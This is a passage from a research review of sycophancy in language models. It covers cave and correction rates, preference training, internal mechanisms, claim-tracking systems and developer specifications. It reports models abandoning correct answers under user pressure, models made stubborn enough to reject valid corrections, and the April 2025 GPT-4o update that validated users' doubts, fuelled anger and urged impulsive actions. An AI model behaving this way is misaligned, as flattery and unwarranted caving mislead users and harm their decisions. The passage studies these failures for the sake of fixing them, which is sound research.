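All four models made fewer corrections when the note came as the user's opinion. Some drop is justified on EX-FEVER, where the correction rate fell by 21 to 36 points, because a model has to take the note's facts largely on trust, and a reference work deserves more weight than "I think". On AQuA the note is a worked solution, which a model can check whoever supplies it. The two Llama models made only slightly fewer corrections there, but Gemma's correction rate fell from 75.9 to 51.9 per cent, which is hard to defend.

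Despite the higher averages, correction rates on TruthfulQA are very low, between 7.3 and 17.1 per cent even with a reference note. Some of these notes require a lot of inference. One question asks for the smallest country of at least one square mile. In the note, Nauru is the third-smallest country, at 8.1 square miles, and Monaco the second-smallest, at 0.8. A model that doesn't answer Nauru may have reasoned badly rather than resisted correction.

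### Training a model to resist

Ma and colleagues then trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to the same conversation and trains a model to favour the preferred reply over the other. One set of pairs trained the models to keep right answers under pressure, and another trained them to correct wrong answers when given evidence. They trained each model on each set alone and on both together.

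The table shows how training on resistance alone and on both sets changed Llama-3.1-8B's results, in percentage points:

| Test | Training | Cave rate | Correction rate, reference note | Correction rate, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resistance | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resistance | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
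| EX-FEVER | Resistance | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resistance | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The worst case was EX-FEVER, where resistance training cut the cave rate by 32.9 points but also cut the correction rate by 48.9 to 53.7 points. The untrained model had corrected about 80 per cent of its wrong answers on similar questions when given a reference note. After training, it would have rejected most of these valid corrections.

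EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so every change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. A model can therefore lower its cave rate by switching answers less often, but its correction rate will also fall. Llama-3.1 seems to have learned to do this. On PopQA, which has no fixed list of answers, the same training made the model less likely to cave and more likely to accept correction.

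Across all the models and tests, resistance training lowered the cave rate in 12 of 16 cases, and in nine of those 12 at least one of the two correction rates also fell. Some of these losses were very small. For instance, Llama-3.2 on PopQA is one of the nine because its correction rate fell 1.2 points when the note was the user's opinion, though its correction rate after reference notes rose 5.0 points and its cave rate fell 28.2 points. The correction rate after reference notes fell by more than ten points in only four cases, all of them Llama models on EX-FEVER or AQuA.

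Training on both sets improved all three measures in nine of 16 cases and had mixed results in the other seven. It removed Llama-3.1's problem on EX-FEVER. But it made Llama-3.2's worse, cutting its correction rate after reference notes by 24.3 points, compared with 18.1 for resistance training alone.

Some of the training had the opposite of its intended effect. Resistance training made Qwen3, the least sycophantic of the four models, give in more often on every test. On EX-FEVER, training the two Llama models only to accept evidence lowered their correction rates after reference notes. The mixture may also have been unbalanced, since Llama-3.1 had 875 pairs about accepting evidence and only 336 about resisting pressure. These failures show that this training was unreliable, not that the two goals are incompatible.

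### How models respond to different sources

Shapira and colleagues give a reason to expect a trade-off. They argue that deferring to a user is one case of models' general tendency to revise their answers in light of whatever the conversation contains. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, varying the source of the claim among the user, a friend of the user's, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources and a lookup tool.

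The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed claims from experts and reference works much more often than claims from the user, and claims from the user more often than claims from the friend. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20, 50 or 90 per cent). When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

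Bayes' rule also gives more weight to a more reliable source, so these effects go in the right direction. But unlike results returned by a tool, the professor and the textbook appeared only in the user's message, and the model could not check them. Most models responded nearly as strongly when the user reported a tool's result as when the tool returned it. A user can therefore make a claim much more persuasive by attributing it to an authority, even if the authority never said it.

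Researchers often explain sycophancy as an attempt to win the user's approval. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in another that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they specified that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had a similar effect in each. The team also checked that the models could use information about who would see the reply, by giving them a separate task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see it.

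The result is good evidence that these models weren't adjusting their answers to please whoever was reading. But approval could still have helped cause the behaviour. If people rewarded agreement during training, a model could have learned to agree even when nobody is there to approve.

### Judging an update before the answer is known

As the museum example showed, an update can be warranted even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model replies, because the model doesn't have the answer key.

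Cave and correction rates do not capture this distinction because they only compare answers with the answer key. The distinction makes little difference in Ma and colleagues' tests because the notes always support the right answer and the pressure always favours a wrong one. This design makes the results easy to interpret, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out misleading evidence. A model trained on such examples could do well by accepting anything that looks like a reference note.

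### Whether less sycophantic models are more stubborn

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often each model adopted a position when the user endorsed it and when a credible source did. In half of the cases the model had started with the right answer and heard a wrong one, and in the other half the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21 per cent of cases and the credible source's in 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent.

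Opus 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also made much less use of good sources. This could be reasonable if Opus 5 was more confident in its answers. Suppose a source that is right 90 per cent of the time contradicts a model on a true-or-false question. A model that was 95 per cent confident should become 68 per cent confident and keep its answer, while one that was 80 per cent confident should become 31 per cent confident and change it. But Opus 5 had got half of the questions wrong, and high confidence in those answers would have been misplaced.

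Confidence might explain the difference between models, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with and without interventions against sycophancy. The interventions were instructions and, for two open models, also steering. The more an intervention reduced adoption of the user's position, the more it tended to reduce adoption of the source's. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

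This is the best behavioural evidence for the trade-off, but the instructions make it harder to interpret. One instruction was to treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate. In most conditions the user reported what the professor or the textbook said, so a model that gave the professor's word less weight was arguably following that instruction. A fairer test would present the evidence outside the user's message, for example in a document the model had retrieved.

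### Shared components inside the models

If one internal mechanism produced both caving and correction, developers would find it hard to reduce caving without also reducing correction. Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons that most affected whether a model switched between a right and a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for caving were also among the 50 most important for accepting evidence, depending on the model. Across all four tests, the overlap was 38 to 90 per cent, whereas chance would produce almost none.

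Some of this overlap probably comes from parts of the model that would help to produce any answer. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate those parts from the ones that respond to an opinion. They studied attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. In some conversations, the user endorsed a wrong option. In others, the researchers swapped the letters of two options, and no opinion was stated. The model's answer might change from D to B in both cases, but the new answer is wrong only when the model is following the user's opinion.

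In Llama-3.1-8B, a group of later heads affected the answer in both kinds of conversation, so they seem to retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ma and colleagues did not make this distinction, and in three of their four models the neurons they identified were most numerous in the final layer, just before the answer. The overlap they found could therefore consist largely of neurons involved in giving any answer.

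Ma and colleagues also found that pressure and evidence shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions. The average similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Lee got 0.785 with a related measure of caving and correction, but withdrew that measurement after the same calculation on randomly shuffled labels gave 0.6 to 0.9. Without a similar check, Ma and colleagues' figures are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

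Shapira and colleagues have better evidence, because they removed part of the model and measured the effect. They searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights, the numbers a model learns in training, that supported sycophantic replies. They kept those most important for answering ordinary questions and following instructions, and set 1,000 of the others to zero. Each model has billions of weights. When a user rejected Llama's answer and favoured another, Llama then changed its answer 48.6 per cent of the time, down from 84.7 per cent. Both models kept most of their general ability. Removing similar weights at random made almost no difference.

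The researchers had chosen these weights without using any claims from experts, textbooks or tools, but the models became less responsive to those claims too. The table shows how far a claim raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the answer it endorsed:

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer after the model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
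| Reliable source endorses the right answer after the model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, removing the weights reduced the influence of the user's false claims by 35 per cent and that of reliable corrections by 53 per cent, so the side effect was larger than the benefit. In Qwen, the reductions were 42 and 25 per cent respectively. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but how much reducing one also reduces the other differs between the models.

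The researchers then selected weights again, using only claims from reliable sources. About 39 per cent of the new selection matched the sycophancy weights in Llama, and 30 per cent did in Qwen. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples, 85 and 70 per cent matched, while about 1 per cent matched when they selected weights for recalling facts. So the shared weights aren't just the ones a model needs to recall facts. But most of the weights selected for sycophancy and for reliable sources weren't shared.

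Sycophancy may have more than one mechanism. When Chen and colleagues changed how the user expressed an opinion, eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same, even if the user described the answer without naming it. With a bare "Are you sure?", only four did. Some of the heads involved in bare challenges seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting a new one. This is another reason not to apply Ma and colleagues' training results to bare challenges.

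Switching off a few of the opinion heads in Llama removed most of its sycophancy and had little effect on its answers when the user stated no opinion. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still correct its answer when the user was right. If these heads carry whatever opinion the user states, switching them off would probably block correct opinions too.

### Whether better methods can avoid the trade-off

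Lee found that caving and correcting no longer go together when a model has room to reason, and attributes much of the apparent tension to short replies. Shapira and colleagues' prompts for the commercial models ended with an instruction to return only an option's letter, so those models couldn't work through the question in their replies. Their results may therefore exaggerate the link. But Lee tested only bare challenges, and room to reason might help less when a model has to decide whether to trust a textbook it can't consult. The source tests need repeating with full replies before anyone can say how much of the trade-off would remain.

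The evidence is stronger that blunt methods are partly responsible for the loss of warranted correction. If every training example rewards keeping the first answer, a model can succeed without learning to tell good reasons from bad ones. Adding examples where the model should change its answer prevents this, and doing so often helped in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

Steering has a similar problem because it usually pushes the model in one direction whatever the user has said. Ma and colleagues tried removing the part of the caving direction that it shared with the evidence direction, and the reverse. The number of settings that improved both correction rates without increasing caving rose from five to ten, out of 36. But the gains were small, and the test had only 120 questions. Llama-3.1's best result was about five fewer cases of caving, three more corrections after reference notes and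 one more when the note was the user's opinion. Picking the best of many settings could produce a result like that by chance.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, had more success with a method that, unlike prompting an agent to log its claims, changes how the model processes the text. The model first marks any user pressure and any relevant information in the prompt. When it answers, the software reduces the influence of the words marked as pressure and increases the influence of the information.

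With this method, five models followed user pressure an average of 18.8 percentage points less often than with the strongest rival method. When the user and a supplied passage favoured different answers, the models followed the passage 5.5 points more often. Much of the benefit came from choosing the right words to alter. When He and colleagues altered the influence of randomly chosen words instead, the gap between how often the models followed the passage and how often they followed the user shrank from 54.1 points to 11.8.

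These results show that one method can increase both resistance to pressure and responsiveness to a passage. They don't show that it improves correction, because He and colleagues excluded questions the models had first got wrong. In the conflicting cases, they also gave the models deliberately false passages and counted following them as success. The method also depends on the model sorting the user's message correctly. If the user says she has just phoned the museum and the model doesn't recognise this as information, the software will suppress the best evidence in the conversation.

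Another approach is to reward correct answers rather than firmness or flexibility. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a correct final answer and each reasoning step that makes progress towards one. The method aims to stop models from abandoning correct beliefs when challenged and from adopting a user's errors. Rewarding correctness could also teach models to accept good corrections, provided the training includes conversations in which the model starts out wrong and the user is right.

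The proportion of such conversations affects how readily the model accepts users' claims. If users' unsupported claims are always wrong in training, the model can learn to ignore them, as it could from Ma and colleagues' resistance examples. If they are right more often than those of real users, the model can learn to accept them too often. To set this proportion well, developers need to know how often real users are right when they object without giving a reason. That rate probably differs between a doctor questioning a diagnosis and a student hoping for a different mark.

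## Tested systems that keep an explicit record of claims

Developers can also give a model a record of what people have claimed in the conversation, without retraining the model. This could help with both faults found in long conversations, because a record can show which claims still stand, but the benefit depends on what goes into the record and who can change it.

### Tracking what each claim rests on

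In *Grounded Continuation*, by He and colleagues, a language model called the Interpreter reads each message and sorts its content into eight kinds of operation, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining a claim or revising one. Ordinary software then applies these operations to a map of the conversation. The map records who made each claim, links it to the claims it rests on, and labels it active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

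In one of their test conversations, a team is choosing software that lets several people edit a document at once. Alice, who has the final say, picks an option on three assumptions: that documents are short, that people edit them in bursts, and that nobody has confirmed a plan for documents that stay in use for months. The map links her decision to all three. If the company later confirms the plan, the system works as follows:

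1. The Interpreter recognises that the news contradicts the third assumption and classifies it as a revision.
2. The software labels the assumption "abandoned" but keeps it in the map.
3. The software follows the links back to every claim that rests on the assumption, then to every claim that rests on those, and so on. It reports that Alice's decision is affected.
4. The team's conclusion about who may open a document has no link to the assumption, so it stands.

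The report in step 3 doesn't change the label on Alice's decision. But if a model later relies on that decision, the software traces what the decision depends on, finds the abandoned assumption, and flags the reply as ungrounded. A reply passes only if its claim and everything that claim depends on are active or resolved. Doyle's truth maintenance system used similar dependency links, but using a language model to extract them from conversation is new.

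He and colleagues prove that the search in step 3 finds every claim with a recorded path to the withdrawn one, and no others. They also prove that no claim in good standing has a recorded objection against it. Both guarantees cover only what is in the map, so if the Interpreter fails to detect that Alice's decision rested on the third assumption, the search will miss the decision. The proofs also assume that the software has matched the model's reply to the right claim in the map.

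Even when the Interpreter follows the rules, it misses some changes because a revision requires an explicit contradiction. If a user says a meeting is on Tuesday and later mentions in passing that it is on Wednesday, the map records a second observation and keeps both active.

The links also don't show whether a claim needs all of its reasons or only one. If Peter supports his thesis with both the almanac and the weather reports, then withdraws the almanac, the system will mark the thesis as ungrounded, although the weather reports still support it. Adding a reason therefore makes a claim easier to overturn. The system could avoid this by using Reed's distinction between linked and convergent premises, or by recording each reason separately, as Doyle did.

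No operation restores a weakened or abandoned claim. If the objection was mistaken, someone has to assert the claim again as a new entry, and the claims that depended on the old entry still point to the old one. Black and Hunter's stores also only grow, but in their system a defeated conclusion can recover without anyone restating it.

### How well the map helps models answer questions

He and colleagues used three existing benchmarks. In each of ReviseQA's 930 scenarios, the system must decide whether a conclusion still follows after each of seven edits to its premises. One part of MemoryAgentBench presents a long stream of facts, replaces 35 to 40 per cent of them along the way, and tests recall of the current ones. BEAM consists of questions about 20 long conversations on varied subjects.

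The researchers compared the map with giving the model the full text and with retrieval, in which software picks out passages that seem relevant to the question, whether or not they are still current. These are the results for the weakest and strongest models on the first two benchmarks:

| Model and test | Full text (% right) | Retrieval (% right) | Map (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReviseQA, first two edits | 12.7 | 35.6 | 54.4 |
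| Qwen2.5-7B, ReviseQA, all seven edits | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o, ReviseQA, first two edits | 47.6 | 50.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, ReviseQA, all seven edits | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, current facts, one step | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, current facts, several steps | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o, current facts, one step | 40.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o, current facts, several steps | 6.0 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

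A ReviseQA scenario counts as correct only if the model answers correctly after every edit up to that point. GPT-4o failed almost two-thirds of the scenarios by the seventh edit even with the map, so a model can have the right premises and still reason badly from them. The full-text figures for GPT-4o on current facts come only from the shortest stream.

The largest gains were on questions that take several steps, such as where someone's employer has its headquarters. Removing outdated facts helps with these questions because a single outdated fact can make the final answer wrong. But on these questions the software also followed links from the names in the question to the facts it needed, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

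BEAM gives better evidence that marking revisions matters. On questions whose evidence included a claim that someone later revised, the average score was 24.9 per cent with the map and 20.2 per cent with retrieval. On questions whose evidence included no revised claims, the scores were almost the same, at 34.7 and 35.3 per cent. However, the researchers used the map to sort the questions into these two groups, so errors in the map could have put some questions in the wrong group.

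For the results in the table, the benchmarks supplied the changes in structured form. When GPT-4o extracted them from the text instead, ReviseQA scores rose or fell by at most 2.3 points. GPT-4o also caught 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that removed a premise the conclusion depended on.

Those texts state their changes plainly. He and colleagues also wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure and change their minds as they go. GPT-4o identified exactly the right operations in only 52 per cent of turns, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 63 per cent, even though both were given definitions of the operations and a summary of the current map. On the four turns that mattered most, where a claim changed standing or a new possibility came up, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30 per cent. These scores do not measure whether the models linked each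 claim to the right reasons.

The search is provably exact when the links are right. It found all the affected steps in 64 test cases, while looking only one link back was enough in 13 of them. GPT-4o did nearly as well without the search, getting 61 cases exactly right from a 51,000-token outline. For a strong model, then, the main advantage of the search in these cases is speed and cost.

With the map, each question about current facts took 97 to 174 tokens, compared with 753 to 811 for retrieval and up to 114,500 for the full text. But extracting the claims from a 6,000-token stream took 96,600 tokens, and it took about 16 questions for the savings over full text to offset that. The map is therefore better suited to a long project that a user keeps returning to than to a short chat.

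### Commitment stores in debates

The system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Persuasio, is closer to Hamblin's games. It applies rules by Henry Prakken to debates in ordinary English. A model classifies each sentence as a move, and four kinds of move change the speaker's store:

- "Claim" adds a statement.
- "Since" adds the reasons given for a statement.
- "Concede" adds a statement the opponent has made.
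- "Retract" removes a statement.

A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. Debaters can also use two other moves, "why" and "question", to ask the other side to respond.

People seldom repeat themselves word for word, so a model checks whether a new claim means the same as one already in the store. For example, "The state spends too much on welfare" and "Welfare spending is too high" should count as one claim. If the model misses the match, a debater who retracts one version may remain committed to the other. If it treats two different claims as equivalent, the new one never enters the store.

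The researchers collected 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine versions of three models: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Crowdworkers who compared short excerpts rated all nine model versions as more persuasive than any of the students. In a second ranking, based on the debate results, the models did substantially worse and the students were competitive with them. The researchers conclude that the models are more fluent than they are skilled at arguing.

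The second ranking is weaker evidence of good argument than that conclusion suggests. A debater wins when the opponent gives up, and the debate is a draw if time runs out first, so a debater who never gives way cannot lose. A model that retracts its opening claim for a good reason loses just like one that gives in to pressure. The models' lower ranking could therefore reflect sycophancy as well as poor reasoning. One misclassified sentence could also end a debate. Because every model version had a commitment store, the study can't show whether having one made the models more consistent.

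### Recording claims before reading the reply

Neither of these systems helps a model decide whether an objection justifies a retraction. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, takes up that problem. Before the agent sees the user's reply, it writes a private checklist of its main claims, with its confidence in each, the evidence for it, and a list of options already rejected. It then follows these rules:

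| Confidence in the claim | The reply names no specific fault | The reply names a specific fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the fault, and revise only if the check finds an error |
| Below 0.5 | Ask a question before changing anything | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

The order matters because a model that assesses its work only after reading the complaint may count the complaint twice, once when it discounts its earlier checks and again when it treats the complaint as new evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, the checklist sets the prior odds before the complaint can affect them.

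In one coding session, the agent had written code for handling website cookies, and its tests passed. The simulated user said the code "doesn't seem right" and asked the agent to redo it. Without a checklist, the agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three of 153 hidden tests. With a checklist, the agent had recorded a confidence of 0.95 and a passing test, so it kept the code and asked which case needed changing.

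Bui tested five Gemini models and measured what amount to cave and correction rates for pieces of work as well as answers. The checklist cut the cave rate from 12.2 to 0.02 per cent in reviews of finished code, where the complaint never named a fault. Without the checklist, a complaint lowered the models' confidence about as much when the code met a requirement as when it didn't.

In a test on reports and calculations, a checklist protected sound drafts from mistaken criticism much better when the models wrote it before reading the criticism. They spoiled 12.0 per cent of sound drafts in that case, compared with 45.3 per cent when they wrote the checklist afterwards and 54.7 per cent when they had none.

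But much of the benefit may not require a record. In another version of the report test, with different reasoning settings, the models spoiled 35 of 75 sound drafts by default, four when told to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, and none with the full checklist. With the original settings, the models spoiled nine drafts even with the full checklist, so a difference of four is not much evidence that the checklist is better than the instruction.

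### The effect on helpful corrections

| Test | Cave rate, no checklist (%) | Cave rate, checklist (%) | Correction rate, no checklist (%) | Correction rate, checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and calculations, five models | 54.7 | 12.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| SycEval questions, average of five models | 11.8 | 5.9 | 62.3 | 50.2 |
| Coding with mixed feedback, checklist every turn, four models | 12.8 | 12.1 | 55.6 | 39.1 |
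| The same, checklist only when unsure | 12.8 | 11.1 | 55.6 | 46.2 |

The correction rates for SycEval follow from the cave rate and balanced accuracy that Bui reports for each model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the correction rate and the share of right answers kept. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, had a cave rate of 9.4 per cent, so it kept 90.6 per cent of its right answers. Its balanced accuracy was 77.4 per cent, which gives a correction rate of 2 × 77.4 − 90.6 = 64.2 per cent. With the checklist, its correction rate was 45.8 per cent. The correction rate fell in all five models, and in four of them it fell further than the cave rate.

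The checklist doesn't always have this drawback. On difficult academic questions where half the hints were right and half were wrong, it raised balanced accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 points in all four models tested. The instruction to stand firm scored within 3 points of the checklist on each model.

The worst results were on financial questions, where the four smaller models often began with a wrong answer and most replies contained a useful hint. The checklist cut their pass rates from 66–74 per cent to 20–52 per cent. When a model records a poor guess with high confidence, that record becomes a reason to reject the correction.

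In the coding sessions with mixed feedback, users sent both mistaken complaints and valid bug reports while the work was in progress. Bui found that writing a checklist every turn could lock in unfinished code, and so also tried writing one only when the agent's overall confidence was below 0.9. Across all four models, agents fixed 18 of 39 real bugs with this selective checklist and 25 of 45 without it. They also completed fewer tasks with it, 36.2 per cent compared with 43.8, although fixed bugs came back less often. The abstract's claim that the selective checklist fixed more real bugs than the standard agent is true of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fixed 17 of 23 with it and 12 of 23 without it, but not of the four models combined.

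The checklist worked better once the agents had finished and tested their code. All four models then broke less working code after mistaken complaints, and three of them ended with more working programs. But the share of valid bug reports after which they changed nothing also rose, from 25 of 98 to 42 of 95.

Bui also describes how a checklist can go wrong over several turns. One agent rightly kept its work after a vague complaint, but in its next checklist it wrote that the work needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After a second complaint, the agent rewrote the code, which then no longer met five of the six goals it had met before. To prevent this, the checklist would have to distinguish a user's statements from test results.

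### Who can withdraw a claim, and what else changes

| System | What it stores | Who can remove a claim | What else it reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map in *Grounded Continuation* | Everyone's claims, their standing, and the reasons and objections | Nobody can delete one, but any speaker can cause it to be marked as abandoned | Every claim with a recorded link to it, however distant |
| Persuasio | Each debater's own claims and concessions | The debater who holds it | Nothing |
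| Bui's checklist | The agent's own claims, with confidence and evidence, and rejected options | The agent, when it updates the checklist | Only the claims that the agent thinks the reply affects |

Letting any speaker overturn a claim is risky because a user's objection may be mistaken. In the engineers' conversation, Alice's explicit contradiction is enough to abandon a hypothesis that Carol proposed. Alice has good evidence, but the rule doesn't require any. If a user types "No, it's closed on Mondays", the map can therefore mark the model's claim about the museum as abandoned, much as AGM's success postulate would require. "Are you sure?" would leave the claim in place because it counts only as a question.

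Under Bui's rules, the agent would check the museum's hours before giving up a well-supported claim. But the checklist has no links between claims, so an agent that withdrew the opening hours would have to work out that the plan for a Monday visit depended on them. The two designs complement each other, because one helps to decide whether to withdraw a claim and the other finds what depended on it, but neither study tested them together.

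Both designs also depend on the right claims getting into the record. In *Recall Isn't Enough*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks each proposed answer against requirements the user has explicitly confirmed. It recalled 1.2 per cent of the facts that were in the user's history but not in the record, while a model reading the raw history recalled 53 per cent. Developers should therefore keep the transcript available alongside any record. None of the three main studies shows how often extraction errors in natural conversation lead to wrong answers, or whether these errors build up over weeks of use.

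The studies also provide little evidence about ordinary users. He and colleagues used benchmarks and conversations they had written, and Bui simulated users whose mistaken criticism was usually brief and vague. The students in the Persuasio debates argued for an assigned side rather than seeking advice. When a decision loses its support, the map can produce a message naming the withdrawn assumption and the ones that remain. Researchers still need to find out whether people who rely on a chat model would understand such a message and reconsider their plans.

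## What developers ask of their chat models, and what deployed models have done

Most people use chat models without a checklist or a map of claims. When they object to an answer, the model's response depends mainly on how its developer trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing the behaviour they want. OpenAI revises its document, the Model Spec, every few months. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a move away from training Claude to follow a simple list.

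These documents are evidence of how the developers intend their models to behave, not of how the models do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec partly describes current models and partly sets a target. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to be open about the gaps, for example in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish about their models.

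### What the rules require

The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the 27 October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) on four questions.

| Question | Model Spec | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| When should the model keep a claim? | When the only reason to change it would be to agree with the user | When dropping it would be flattery, or would misstate how confident the model is |
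| When should it withdraw one? | When it realises it was mistaken | When evidence and sound reasoning no longer support the claim |
| Should it say so openly? | Yes, without waiting for the user to ask | Yes, it should be honest about its mistakes |
| Should it repair what rested on the claim? | No rule for claims, but agents should disclose actions that are hard to reverse | No specific rule, but Claude should take responsibility for its mistakes |

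OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in December 2025 mainly concerned teenagers. A revision on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes mention no change to the rule on sycophancy, though they refer to some other small changes.

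Under OpenAI's rule about agreeing with users, a model shouldn't change its answer just to agree with a user who types "No, it's closed on Mondays", though it may acknowledge why she thinks so. The rule does allow the model to change its answer if it has so little confidence in it that her doubt is reason enough. This case is harder because nobody can tell from a single reply whether the model changed its answer for that reason or just to agree with her.

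Anthropic treats the matter as part of honesty. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes the company's view that people "need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us". Under the constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. The first requirement is hard to check because it has long been hard to say what a program believes. Calibration is easier to check, since researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

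Anthropic's firmest instructions to Claude are about values. Anthropic tells Claude to resist persistent pressure to change its basic values. It also sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which Claude should keep to even when it can't immediately answer an argument for crossing them. These limits work much like Krabbe's axioms. Anthropic rightly doesn't protect ordinary factual claims this way, because that would make Claude stubborn about them.

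### How confident a model needs to be

Neither developer specifies how much evidence a model needs before it withdraws a claim. OpenAI comes closest, with a ranking of possible answers from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

Withdrawing a claim is therefore better than hedging it if the claim is wrong, even if the model has nothing to put in its place, but worse if the claim is right. A model that has just heard an objection doesn't know whether its claim is right, and a ranking doesn't specify how confident the model must be to hedge rather than withdraw.

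Suppose that a hedged right answer is worth 1 point, no answer is worth nothing, and a hedged wrong answer costs 1 point. A model with confidence *p* should then keep its hedged claim if *p* is above 0.5. If a hedged wrong answer costs 4 points instead, the model should keep the claim only if:

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.8.

Both sets of values fit OpenAI's ranking, but they give different results in the museum example. After one bare challenge, the model was 0.71 confident that the museum opened on Mondays, so it should keep the claim under the first set and withdraw it under the second. The first set seems reasonable for a museum visit, and the second for a medicine dose. A usable rule would therefore have to consider what the user stands to lose.

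### Admitting a mistake and repairing the damage

Both developers want the model to admit its mistakes. OpenAI's rule applies only once the model realises that it was wrong, so it doesn't cover mistakes the model hasn't noticed. Neither developer separately requires the model to explain the change, though a user would need that explanation to decide which of the model's other answers to doubt.

The largest omission is a rule about repairing work that relied on a withdrawn claim. Suppose the model plans a whole day around its claim about the museum, then withdraws the claim. Honesty requires it to admit the mistake, but no specific rule requires it to reconsider the rest of the plan, such as lunch at the café next door. A general duty to be helpful covers this in principle, but models in Lin and colleagues' experiments sometimes acknowledged a correction and left the work unchanged, so an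 explicit rule seems worthwhile.

OpenAI has been more specific about actions than about claims. In September 2025 it added principles for agents, which can take actions such as buying tickets. Under these principles, agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer approaches they can undo. A similar principle would suit claims. If a model's reply included "this plan depends on the museum being open on Monday", a later correction would be much easier to act on.

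The August 2026 clarification about false premises might also help, depending on whose premises it covers. It most obviously applies when a user's question assumes something untrue, but in a long conversation the false premise is often one the model introduced several turns earlier.

### How closely models follow the rules

Researchers have tried to measure compliance with these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an independent audit of 16 models that used other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 per cent on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on OpenAI's. The audit came before Anthropic's new constitution.

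OpenAI has since published its own test of compliance with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report compliance rates of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the entire Spec, including its rules on style and conflicting instructions, so a model could score well and still drop a correct answer whenever a user typed "Are you sure?"

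### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of one failure to meet its own rules. On Friday 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

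OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described more serious effects. The model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

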